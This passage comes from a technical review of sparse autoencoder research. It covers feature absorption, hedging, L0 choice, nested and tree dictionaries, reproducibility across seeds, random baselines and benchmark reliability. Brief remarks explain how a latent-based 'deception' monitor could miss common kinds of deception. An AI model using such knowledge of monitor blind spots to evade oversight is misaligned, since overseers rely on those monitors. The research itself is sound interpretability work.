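Partial absorption is likely when a narrower concept usually, but not always, appears with a broader one. In one simulation by Chanin and colleagues, the narrower feature appeared with the broader one 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. The broad latent's activation was 1.00 when its feature appeared alone and 0.67 when both features appeared. Absorption can therefore occur even when concepts aren't strictly nested. A latent that still activates can also be misleading, because its activation may understate how strongly the concept is present.

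The alternative dictionary misdescribes the network only if later layers use a shared "animal" direction, and the loss contains no information about that.

### A test with known answers

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models by studying which letter a word starts with. A word's first letter is unambiguous, and the concepts are nested, because every occurrence of "short" is a word that starts with S. Researchers can also ask a model for a word's first letter and check which latents affect its answer.

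The experiments used Gemma 2 2B and public Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The researchers also trained autoencoders on two smaller models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the word in question and found the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. No autoencoder's latents matched the probes on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The latents tended to have high precision and low recall when L0 (the average number of active latents) was low, and low precision and high recall when it was high.

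One autoencoder in layer 3 had a latent for "starts with S" with an F1 of 0.81. This latent didn't fire on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. Its vector was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as the "starts with S" latent's vector was, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

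Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model relied on that contribution. They set each latent to zero in turn and measured how much the model's score for S fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Removing the "short" latent lowered this relative score by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent's vector and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. These results show, as the loss cannot, that the model's answer depended on a direction that many words starting with S share, and that for this word the autoencoder had included that direction in the "short" latent.

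To measure how often this happens, they collected the words that the probe classified correctly but that did not activate the letter's main latents. They counted a case as absorption if a single other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and its vector pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words starting with that letter that the probe classified correctly. They did not count separate latents for capital and lowercase L as absorption, because together those latents cover the concept.

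Every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, showed absorption, whatever its size or sparsity. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0, and it varied widely between letters. The measured rates are probably too low, because the count leaves out partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents. The count also covers only the first 18 layers of Gemma 2 2B. In later layers, the model has already moved the first-letter information to the position where it answers, so changing the latents at the original word has little effect.

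Spelling is an unusual property, so the rates for first letters may not apply to concepts such as "animal". But the same pattern also occurs with meanings. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) studied a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Sue" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. The Arabic-script latent that did not fire on some instances of "al-" also fits this pattern.

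When a monitor relies on one latent, which cases the latent misses matters more than how often it misses on average. A "deception" latent might detect most examples but miss the kinds of deception that are common enough to have their own latents. Testing it on a random sample would reveal this only if the sample included those kinds.

### Concepts that occur together

The sparsity penalty can also distort concepts that aren't nested, such as colour and shape. Suppose every input is an object with one of three colours and one of three shapes, and its activation is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. All six vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. A dictionary could represent these activations with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, or with nine, one for each combination.

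| | Six separate latents | Nine combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents per object | 2 | 1 |
| Total activation per object | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Latents that fire on a red triangle | "red", "triangle" | "red triangle" |

The encoder can pick out red triangles by adding the readings for "red" and "triangle" and subtracting a threshold of 1, because the sum is 2 for a red triangle and at most 1 for anything else. The nine-latent dictionary therefore has the lower loss, although it has no latent for "red". Bussmann and colleagues call this feature composition.

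Ten colours and ten shapes require 20 latents if each concept has its own, or 100 if each combination does. Adding ten sizes raises these totals to 30 and 1,000. A dictionary with only a few spare latents can still use them for the most common combinations. If it has a seventh latent for "red triangle", the penalty is lowest when the "red" and "triangle" latents are both off on red triangles. Each of those latents then misses some examples of its concept, which lowers its recall. The same happens in absorption, although here neither concept implies the other.

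A "red triangle" latent is therefore weak evidence that the network has a feature for red triangles. A better test is to compare activations directly. If the network only adds a colour to a shape, then

h(red triangle) − h(red square) = h(blue triangle) − h(blue square)

because both sides equal the "triangle" vector minus the "square" vector. If the two sides differ by more than noise, the activation for at least one of the combinations contains something beyond the sum, possibly a feature for the combination.

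Several narrow concepts under the same heading may also occur together, as when a text mentions apples, pears and bananas. A strong enough penalty then favours the broad latent over the narrow ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this happens if the penalty is a fixed cost λ for each active latent. They give each fruit the vector *v* + α*r*, where *v* is common to all fruit and *r* is specific to one. Representing *k* fruits with *k* latents costs λ*k* and leaves no error. Using a single "fruit" latent costs λ and leaves an error of α²*k*. The single latent is cheaper when

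λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For three fruits with α = 1, the threshold is 1.5. For one fruit, the broad latent never has an advantage, since it saves no places. Zhang and colleagues also use "absorption" for the case where the broad latent replaces the narrow ones, although in the first-letter experiments a narrow latent takes over cases from a broad one.

Their simulations agree with the formula to within 15% in all 30 settings, but they compare the two losses directly, so they mostly confirm the arithmetic. Autoencoders trained on artificial data switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. Evidence from the small language model Pythia-160m is less direct. The directions in its dictionaries were arranged roughly as the formula predicts, but adding a "child" direction to the activations had the same median effect on the output as adding the "parent" direction, so the experiment doesn't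 show that the model has a separate feature for the parent.

### Too few latents

Absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries, but using a smaller one causes a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that when a dictionary has fewer latents than the network has features, its latents mix in parts of the features that the dictionary leaves out.

The animal example shows why. Suppose the dictionary has room for one latent, and ignore the offset. If the latent points along *a*, it rebuilds other animals perfectly and misses *d* on every dog text, so the average squared error over animal texts is 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. Tilting it towards *d* makes the reconstruction of other animals slightly worse and that of dogs much better. The best direction is about 0.94*a* + 0.35*d*, with errors of

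other animals: 1 − 0.94² ≈ 0.12

dogs: 2 − (0.94 + 0.35)² ≈ 0.35

and an average of about 0.19. The latent with the lower error represents neither "animal" nor "dog", but a mixture whose proportions depend on how common dogs are in the training data.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure for accurate reconstruction |
| Latents available | One for each concept | Fewer than there are concepts |
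| How the concepts are related | One usually implies the other | Any correlation |
| Effect on the "animal" latent | Stops firing on dogs | Vector tilts towards "dog" |
| Worse in | Larger dictionaries | Smaller dictionaries |

Hedging also affects cross-cutting concepts. If "square" has no latent of its own, a "blue" latent will include some "square" when most blue things are square, and a negative amount when blue things are rarely square. In simulations, a strong sparsity penalty could prevent positive mixing between concepts that were correlated but not nested, because the mixed latent fired on additional inputs, which the penalty discourages. It did not prevent negative mixing, or mixing between nested concepts.

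To detect hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder, added 64 latents and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a concept that now had its own latent, the old latent's vector should lose that part. They measured how far the old vectors moved along the new ones. They compared this with the movement in an identical autoencoder that received the same extra training but no new latents, and subtracted the movement along random vectors.

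In tests of dictionaries with 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much stronger at 4,096 latents and below, but even the largest dictionary showed some. In one case, a single added latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to style sheets. So choosing a dictionary size partly means choosing between two errors, gaps in the broad latents or mixtures of related concepts.

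### Too few active latents

A sparse autoencoder can mix features even when it has enough latents to represent each one separately, if too few latents may fire at once. If an activation contains five features but only three latents may fire, the reconstruction error is lower when those three also represent parts of the other two features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0, the number of latents that fire on an input, therefore has a correct value, although researchers often treat it as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy.

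The first test used five artificial features, of which two were active on average. One of the five tended to appear with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, training moved the autoencoder away from the correct solution even when it started there, and the latents for the other four features each took on a component of the feature that tended to appear with them. Reversing the correlation made this component negative.

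In a larger simulation with 50 features, 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare autoencoders by their reconstruction error at a given L0. Here, they would have chosen the trained autoencoder, which mixed features in every latent, over the correct dictionary. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct.

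In a real language model, nobody knows how many features are active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how similar the latents' vectors are, since vectors that contain parts of the same features should be more similar. In the simulation, the average similarity was lowest at the true L0. For autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Probes limited to a few latents also worked best at an L0 of around 200. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, which may help explain the disappointing probing results that Kantamneni and colleagues reported.

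The figure of 200 is less certain than the simulations. For Gemma, the similarity was almost flat over a wide range, which makes it better at ruling out a very low L0 than at identifying the best one. The right value may also differ between concepts. In the first-letter experiments, the cleanest latents appeared at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves found signs that at an L0 of 750 some latents were firing too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, performed better than BatchTopK ones when L0 was high, perhaps for this reason. (BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can vary from one input to the next.)

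### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues tried to prevent absorption by changing the loss. Their Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries at once, each containing all the smaller ones. Its loss adds up their reconstruction errors:

error with the first m₁ latents + error with the first m₂ latents + … + error with all latents

Each smaller dictionary must rebuild the activation without the later latents. Suppose the smallest one contains only the "animal" latent. On a dog text, the smallest dictionary has a squared error of 1 if this latent fires, and 2 if it doesn't, because the dictionary then produces nothing. Its error therefore increases if the "dog" latent represents both concepts and the "animal" latent stays off.

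The same design discourages composition, in which one latent represents a combination of concepts. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary of six latents can reconstruct all nine combinations by using a separate latent for each colour and each shape, but it can't hold nine combined latents. Once the separate latents have reconstructed a red triangle, a later latent for "red triangle" has no error left to reduce.

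In a simulation with nested features, a Matryoshka autoencoder's broad latent still fired when one of the narrower features was present, but an ordinary autoencoder's did not. Bussmann and colleagues report that, on Gemma 2 2B with an average of 40 active latents, Matryoshka autoencoders had substantially lower absorption rates than standard ones. Their latents' vectors were also less similar to one another. This suggests less composition, since in the example above two combined latents that share a colour have a cosine similarity of 0.5, while separate latents have 0. The Matryoshka autoencoders' reconstruction was slightly worse.

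Chanin and colleagues identified a less visible drawback of Matryoshka training. The inner dictionaries are prone to hedging because they are small. If the smallest dictionary has one latent, its average error is 0.30 when the latent points along *a* but only 0.19 when it tilts towards "dog". Matryoshka training therefore reduces one kind of error partly by increasing hedging.

Absorption subtracts some of "dog" from the encoder of the "animal" latent and hedging adds some, so Chanin and colleagues gave the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss to make the two errors cancel. In a simulation with one broad feature and three narrower ones, a weight of 0.25 for the inner dictionary gave almost perfect latents. On Gemma 2 2B, they nested dictionaries of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. Giving each one about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one kept absorption low and improved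 the scores for probing, feature splitting and one test of removing concepts, compared with both the ordinary design and the standard Matryoshka design. Scores on a related test, of removing spurious correlations, were better with higher weights for the inner dictionaries, and they could not explain the difference. They also showed that no single weight can always balance the errors for every concept, because the amount of mixing depends on how often the concepts occur together.

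Nesting also does not guarantee that another training run would find the same broad latents, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

### Trees of latents

A Matryoshka autoencoder puts broad latents before narrow ones, but doesn't record which narrow latent belongs to which broad one. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build this relation into the autoencoder. They arrange the latents in layers and assign each latent below the top a parent. A child can fire only if its parent does:

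child's activation = its usual activation if the parent is active, otherwise 0

A "dog" latent under "animal" could fire only when "animal" was active. As in the Matryoshka design, the loss includes the reconstruction error after each layer. Training also moves child latents that have stopped firing to parents that fire often or whose inputs are poorly reconstructed.

Cao and colleagues compared the designs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, mostly with dictionaries of about 24,000 latents and an L0 between 32 and 80. On the first-letter test, Tree SAEs showed about as little absorption as Matryoshka autoencoders and less than TopK ones. With about 6,000 latents, they did better than Matryoshka autoencoders, and with about 49,000 the two did roughly equally well. Tree SAEs reconstructed their input more accurately than both other designs, but showed slightly more composition than the Matryoshka version.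 Their main drawback was that they had more dead latents, which almost never fire.

Requiring a parent latent to be active whenever its child is active doesn't ensure that the two are related in meaning. In one Tree SAE, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active whenever another latent fired on "Republican" or "Democrat". An "animal" latent could also meet the requirement by firing very weakly on dogs while the "dog" latent supplied nearly all of the "animal" signal. A test that checks only for inactive latents would miss this partial absorption.

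A tree also suits nested concepts better than cross-cutting ones, because each latent has only one parent. "Terrier" fits under "dog", and "dog" under "animal". But a latent for French legal texts could go under "French" or under "legal text", not both. If it goes under "French", the rule doesn't stop it from absorbing "legal text".

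## Is the same feature found again, and is it better than a random one?

A sparse autoencoder begins training with random weights that are unrelated to the network it is meant to describe. If one of its latents corresponds to a feature of that network, an autoencoder trained from different random weights should contain a very similar latent. The latent should also be more useful than one with a random vector. Many latents do not reappear when the starting weights change, and the usual quality measures are surprisingly poor tests of whether a latent is more useful than a random one.

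### When do two latents count as the same?

The latents in a dictionary have no natural order, so researchers first have to match the latents in one dictionary to those in another. They usually compare the latents' vectors by cosine similarity, the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Many-to-one matching pairs each latent in the first dictionary with the most similar latent in the second, so several latents can share a match. One-to-one matching uses each latent at most once and chooses the pairs that maximize total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. Suppose one run has "apple" and "pear" latents, both with a similarity of 0.8 to a "fruit" latent in another run. Many-to-one matching counts both as found again, but one-to-one matching can pair only one of them with "fruit".

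The choice of matching rule makes little difference in practice. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found almost the same share of matches with either rule. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two rules' sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%.

The threshold matters more. Most studies count two latents as the same feature if their similarity is at least 0.7, which is an angle of about 46 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random vectors almost never come that close, but the vectors of overlapping concepts can. Take the animal example again. One run has an "animal" latent along *a* and a "dog" latent along *d*, and another has the same "animal" latent but a "dog" latent along *a* + *d*. The similarity of the two "dog" latents is

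d · (a + d) / √2 = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707

so they just pass. A threshold of 0.7 would report perfect agreement between a dictionary with absorption and one without it, while a threshold of 0.75 would report that half the latents differ.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared an autoencoder trained on 50 million activations with one trained on 500 million, matching their latents once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. Both matchings gave the same partner for 83% of the latents, but only 29% also had a similarity above 0.7 in both. A looser criterion would accept pairs with little in common. In another comparison, one pair with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6 matched a latent for medical topics with one for mathematical expressions and code.

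### Why the published figures differ

Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They called a latent shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both paired it with the same latent in the other autoencoder, with a similarity above 0.7 each time. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, 2025) instead reported the average similarity of matched decoder vectors. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, 2026) applied a one-to-one test with the 0.7 threshold to a much smaller autoencoder.

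| Study | Network | Latents | Shared latents | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% | – |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% | – |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | – | 0.80 |
| Venhoff and colleagues | ORZ-7B | 15 | 93% | 0.89 |

The 0.80 is an average similarity across pairs of latents, so it doesn't show what share of latents the autoencoders have in common. The average would be 0.80 if every pair had that similarity, and all the latents would count as shared, but it would also be 0.80 if half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, and then only half would count. Song and colleagues also tried several settings for each kind of autoencoder and reported the most consistent one, so their figure shows what is attainable with careful tuning. Their test also placed no requirement on the encoder.

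Dictionary size explains much of the remaining difference, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between runs in larger dictionaries. Venhoff and colleagues wanted a short list of the kinds of step a model takes when it reasons, such as checking a result or backtracking. They averaged the activations over each sentence of reasoning and trained an autoencoder with 15 latents. Across five runs, an average of 14 of the 15 latents had a match. With so few latents, each has to capture a major source of variation, which leaves less room for different solutions. But small dictionaries are also prone to hedging, which produces latents that mix features. These mixtures depend on the data, which is the same in every run, so a mixture could reappear as reliably as a real feature.

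Shared starting weights can also inflate agreement between autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same random seed. They suspect this helped another team match latents between neighbouring layers.

Researchers disagree about whether ReLU or TopK autoencoders are more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU autoencoders than between TopK ones, even at the same sparsity, and Gerasimov and colleagues agree. Song and colleagues found the opposite, but their ReLU dictionaries had more latents that rarely fired, and these lowered the average similarity. Rare latents were also less consistent in their TopK dictionaries, where the average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent.

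There is a mathematical reason to expect TopK autoencoders to agree. Suppose exactly *k* latents are active on every input, reconstruction is perfect, and no two different combinations of *k* latents give the same activation. Song and colleagues use a known theorem to show that, with suitable data, any two such dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scale of their vectors. For *n* latents, the theorem uses

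k × (number of ways to choose k latents from n)²

examples. With 16 latents, 3 of them active, that is 3 × 560² = 940,800. With 16,384 latents and 64 active, the number has more than 300 digits. Real reconstructions aren't perfect either, so the theorem helps to explain why runs could agree without guaranteeing that they will.

Two good dictionaries can also differ because they have more latents than there are true features. In one simulation, Song and colleagues used 80 true features and 160 latents. The true features had an average similarity of 0.95 to their matched latents, but two learned dictionaries had an average similarity of only 0.77 to each other. Several latents matched the same feature well, and the extra latents differed between runs.

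### Which latents come back?

An average says nothing about any particular latent. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at once. All 96 trained on a billion activations in the same order, and only the starting weights differed. For each latent in one run, they looked for a decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each of the other 95:

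reappearance probability = number of runs with a match / 95

A latent with a match in 76 of the other runs has a reappearance probability of 0.8. The average probability was about 0.75, so two runs typically shared three quarters of their latents. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if its probability was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

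A language model described the texts on which each latent fired. Typical stable latents responded to reflexive pronouns, to the phrase "no longer", or to "so as to" and similar constructions. Typical unstable latents responded to the letters "wr" or "Tro" at the start of a word. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of the descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. In a test on 100 latents, GPT-5 distinguished stable from unstable latents with 88% accuracy using only the descriptions.

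To compare how much stable and unstable latents matter, the researchers switched off latents from each group. They measured the fall in explained variance (the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures) and the increase in GPT-2's prediction error when the reconstruction replaced the original activation. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still worsened both measures much more.

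These are averages over ordinary text, so a latent that fires on one token in 500 can't affect them much, even if it matters a great deal when it fires. Someone who wants to monitor a rare concept such as deception therefore can't rely much on this result.

An unstable latent may still be part of something that reappears. Suppose one run has three latents along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has these three, which are also at right angles to one another:

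(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

Every similarity between the two sets is either 0.67 or −0.33, so no latent has a match at 0.7. But both sets span exactly the same space, so the runs differ only in how they divide that part of activation space into latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence in GPT-2 that unstable latents from different runs vary along similar directions. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents described the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as those runs' own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their vectors in one run also worked about as well in another.

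The shared region is fairly large, however. The unstable latents spread over the equivalent of roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a typical random vector's squared length. The stronger evidence is that directions from one run worked nearly as well in other runs as those runs' own directions, whether the comparison used few directions or many.

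In a simulation, a shared region was enough to cause instability. Of 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 had independent random directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, while the latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of about 0.25. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove all unstable latents in GPT-2 arise the same way. A graded property that occupies a curve or surface is one possible source of such regions.

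### Can training make latents more stable?

Training for longer isn't enough to make every latent stable, since about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion activations. Allowing fewer active latents helps more. Reducing *k* from 80 to 32 raised the stable share from 50% to 62%, but reconstruction got worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that latents mix features when *k* is too low. Lowering *k* may therefore make a dictionary more reproducible but less accurate.

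Archetypal autoencoders, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025 and tested on vision models, restrict the vectors themselves. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, the method ties each latent's vector to archetypes, which are reference points derived from the training data. This reduces the number of equally good dictionaries that two runs on the same data could produce. Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction when they tried the method on text, and Song and colleagues warn that such constraints may limit what a dictionary can represent.

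The constraint may also favour one way of dividing overlapping concepts. In the animal example, some texts have the activation *a* and others *a* + *d*, but none has *d* alone. Vectors anchored to typical activations would probably include a "dog" latent along *a* + *d* rather than one along *d* for what is specific to dogs. Different runs would then find the same latents because of the constraint.

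Gerasimov and colleagues propose pooling the latents of many runs instead. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 latents most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed its input almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder and had far fewer unstable latents. The brief training made some latents less reproducible, which suggests that less stable directions help reconstruction. The method requires training several autoencoders to produce one.

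### How much better than random?

A latent that reappears in every run may still be wrong, because every run may make the same mistake. In a simulation, researchers can check the latents against known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at once. Some features were common and others extremely rare. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity.

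All four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, which many researchers would consider reasonably good. But the TopK autoencoder recovered only 43% of the features, and the JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% and the other designs almost none, although they still explained about 67% of the variance.

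The simulation supports the narrower claim that good reconstruction doesn't imply correct latents, but it is less informative about how many features autoencoders recover from real networks. Korznikov and colleagues argue that the task was easy because the features occurred independently, but the space was very crowded, which made the task harder. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the typical interference is √(20/100), or 0.45. If Gemma 2 2B has 160 active features in its 2,304 dimensions, it is 0.26.

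In a real network, nobody has a list of the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones. They built three kinds of baseline:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent has a random vector that never changes. Training can only adjust when the latent fires and how strongly.
- In the frozen encoder, random vectors determine what each latent responds to. Training can adjust the threshold for firing and the decoder's vectors.
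- In the soft-frozen decoder, each latent's vector can change, but its similarity to its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.

They trained these baselines and ordinary, fully trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents each, and compared them on three common measures besides reconstruction. The first was how well a language model could predict from a latent's description whether a text would activate that latent. The baselines scored 0.87 and the fully trained autoencoders 0.90. On probing for a concept with a single latent, the baselines scored 0.69 and the fully trained autoencoders 0.72.

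The third measure was targeted editing. For example, researchers replace some of the latents' values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. Baselines scored 0.73 on this measure and trained autoencoders scored 0.72.

The closest results mostly came from the soft-frozen decoder, which is less random than its name suggests. Suppose a latent starts along a random vector *r* at right angles to a real feature *f*. Training can move it to

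0.8r + 0.6f

which has a similarity of 0.8 to *r* and 0.6 to *f*. In 2,304 dimensions, a random vector would typically have a similarity of about 0.02 to *f*, so the latent has learned a lot. Yet by the usual threshold of 0.7, it still counts as the same feature as the random vector it started from, and as a different one from *f*.

The fully frozen versions did worse on most measures. A JumpReLU autoencoder had an explained variance of 0.85 when fully trained and 0.79 with a soft-frozen decoder, but only 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.60 with a frozen encoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents had descriptions that scored above 0.7. On editing, the frozen decoder scored 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the trained version.

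On probing, though, an autoencoder with a frozen decoder could match the fully trained one, and both scored 0.70 at one sparsity level. Korznikov and colleagues note that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. In the editing test, researchers also train a mask to select which latents to swap, so the mask may account for part of the result.

Korznikov and colleagues noticed that fully trained vectors often stay close to their random starting points, and suggest that small adjustments may produce most of the improvement in reconstruction. If so, that would help explain why runs with different starting weights produce different latents. Not all latents can stay close to their starting points, because those that reappear in almost every run must have moved to the same place from different starts.

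### Autoencoders on random networks

One can also randomise the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the models' weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, in some cases keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. They also tested the models as they were before training. As a control, they gave a trained model new random noise in place of a token's vector each time the token appeared.

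In the larger models, descriptions of latents predicted where they fired about equally well for random and trained networks. Only the control scored near chance. A random network can't have learned what a dog is, but it still receives the same vector each time the token "dog" appears, and may pass on enough of it for a latent to detect the token. The description "fires on the word dog" would then be accurate, but it wouldn't describe anything the network had learned.

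In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens than those in earlier layers, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random networks, most latents still responded to only one or a few tokens in later layers. The average score for descriptions did not reflect this difference.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply across a wide range of matching thresholds, although many latents still had high-scoring descriptions. This is some of the best evidence that stable latents reflect something the network learned.

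### When a label says too much

A high-scoring description can also be wrong. Ronge and colleagues examined a latent in Llama 3.1 that an automatic system had labelled "references to coffee". It fired on "coffee shop", but also on "coffin", because it responded to the letters "coff". They suppressed the latent and had the model complete a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The original model wrote about a coffin, while the altered one used words such as "casket", so the latent was affecting the spelling rather than the topic.

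Another latent, labelled as about Morocco, fired on "mor" within other words. A third had the label "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" but also fired on "exposure" in a passage about photography.

The usual scoring method can easily miss such errors. Suppose 98% of the texts that activate the "coff" latent are about coffee. An evaluator who has only the label "coffee" sees 50 texts that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't. It classifies 49 of the first group correctly and, if no random text mentions coffee, all 50 of the second. It scores 99%, and the one error is easy to dismiss as noise. As with probes, the result depends on the negative examples. Texts about funerals would test the label properly, but someone has to think to include them.

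Ronge and colleagues chose their cases by hand, so these examples don't show how common such labels are. They also found latents whose labels held up, including another coffee latent that fired on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese. The two coffee latents had nearly the same label, and only tests outside the usual examples revealed the difference.

### Can the benchmarks tell good autoencoders from bad ones?

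The weak results against random baselines could mean that the trained latents are poor or that the tests are. Chanin examined six tests from SAEBench, a standard collection, by repeating them on the same autoencoder and running them at many points during training. Where possible, Chanin also ran them on artificial data with known features.

Two tests did especially badly. In spurious correlation removal, a probe is trained on biased data, for instance data in which all the doctors are male. Researchers switch off the latents most closely associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation, they switch off the latents for one class and check whether this harms that class's probe more than the others. When researchers switched off 500 latents, both scores fell as the autoencoders trained. On artificial data, a dictionary of the true features with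 exactly correct activations scored below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders on the first test.

This casts doubt on some earlier comparisons. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso used both tests when they reweighted Matryoshka autoencoders. They could not explain why different weights scored best on each test, but the tests' unreliability may be the reason.

On artificial data, probing scores mostly rose with how similar the learned features were to the true ones, but they came close to their maximum too early. With 16 latents, nearly every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99 on features that its dictionary was large enough to hold, even though the average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. When Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka designs, trained three times each, a different design scored highest for each training seed on several tests.

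For the standard one-latent probing test, Chanin estimates that two single-run scores must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 in the random-baseline comparison is smaller than that, so one dictionary may be better than the other without the test being able to detect it.

### What defenders answer

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a complete list of the features a network uses. They compared nine runs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of a run's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, such as one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

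Song and colleagues reply that instability depends partly on design and tuning, and that even a division valued only for its usefulness is more useful if other researchers can reproduce it. They disagree that the field should move on to circuits and higher-level concepts, because an explanation built from latents that change with every run would be hard to verify. They also found that matched latents with similar vectors tend to have similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of their descriptions at 8.3 out of 10 for the closest pairs and 1.7 for the most distant.

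Some critics claim less than their main results suggest. Korznikov and colleagues use their baselines to criticize how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not to judge the method itself. They think a new design that clearly beat the baselines would be better evidence of real features. Heap and colleagues accept that an autoencoder trained on a random network may be describing it correctly, because even random weights preserve some of the structure of the text.

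Defenders have a good case for common, stable latents, which reappear across runs, account for most of the reconstruction and mostly disappear when the network is random. Their case is weaker for rare concepts. Song and colleagues themselves call consistency for rare but potentially critical features an open problem, and recommend reporting consistency separately for common and rare latents.

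## Do broad features survive as the dictionary grows?

If a dictionary of 512 latents has one latent for a broad concept, a dictionary of 16,384 may have several narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. If the larger dictionary also has the broad latent, someone looking for "animal" can train the largest dictionary their compute allows. If the broad latent disappears, the features a network seems to have depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

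### From one latent to many

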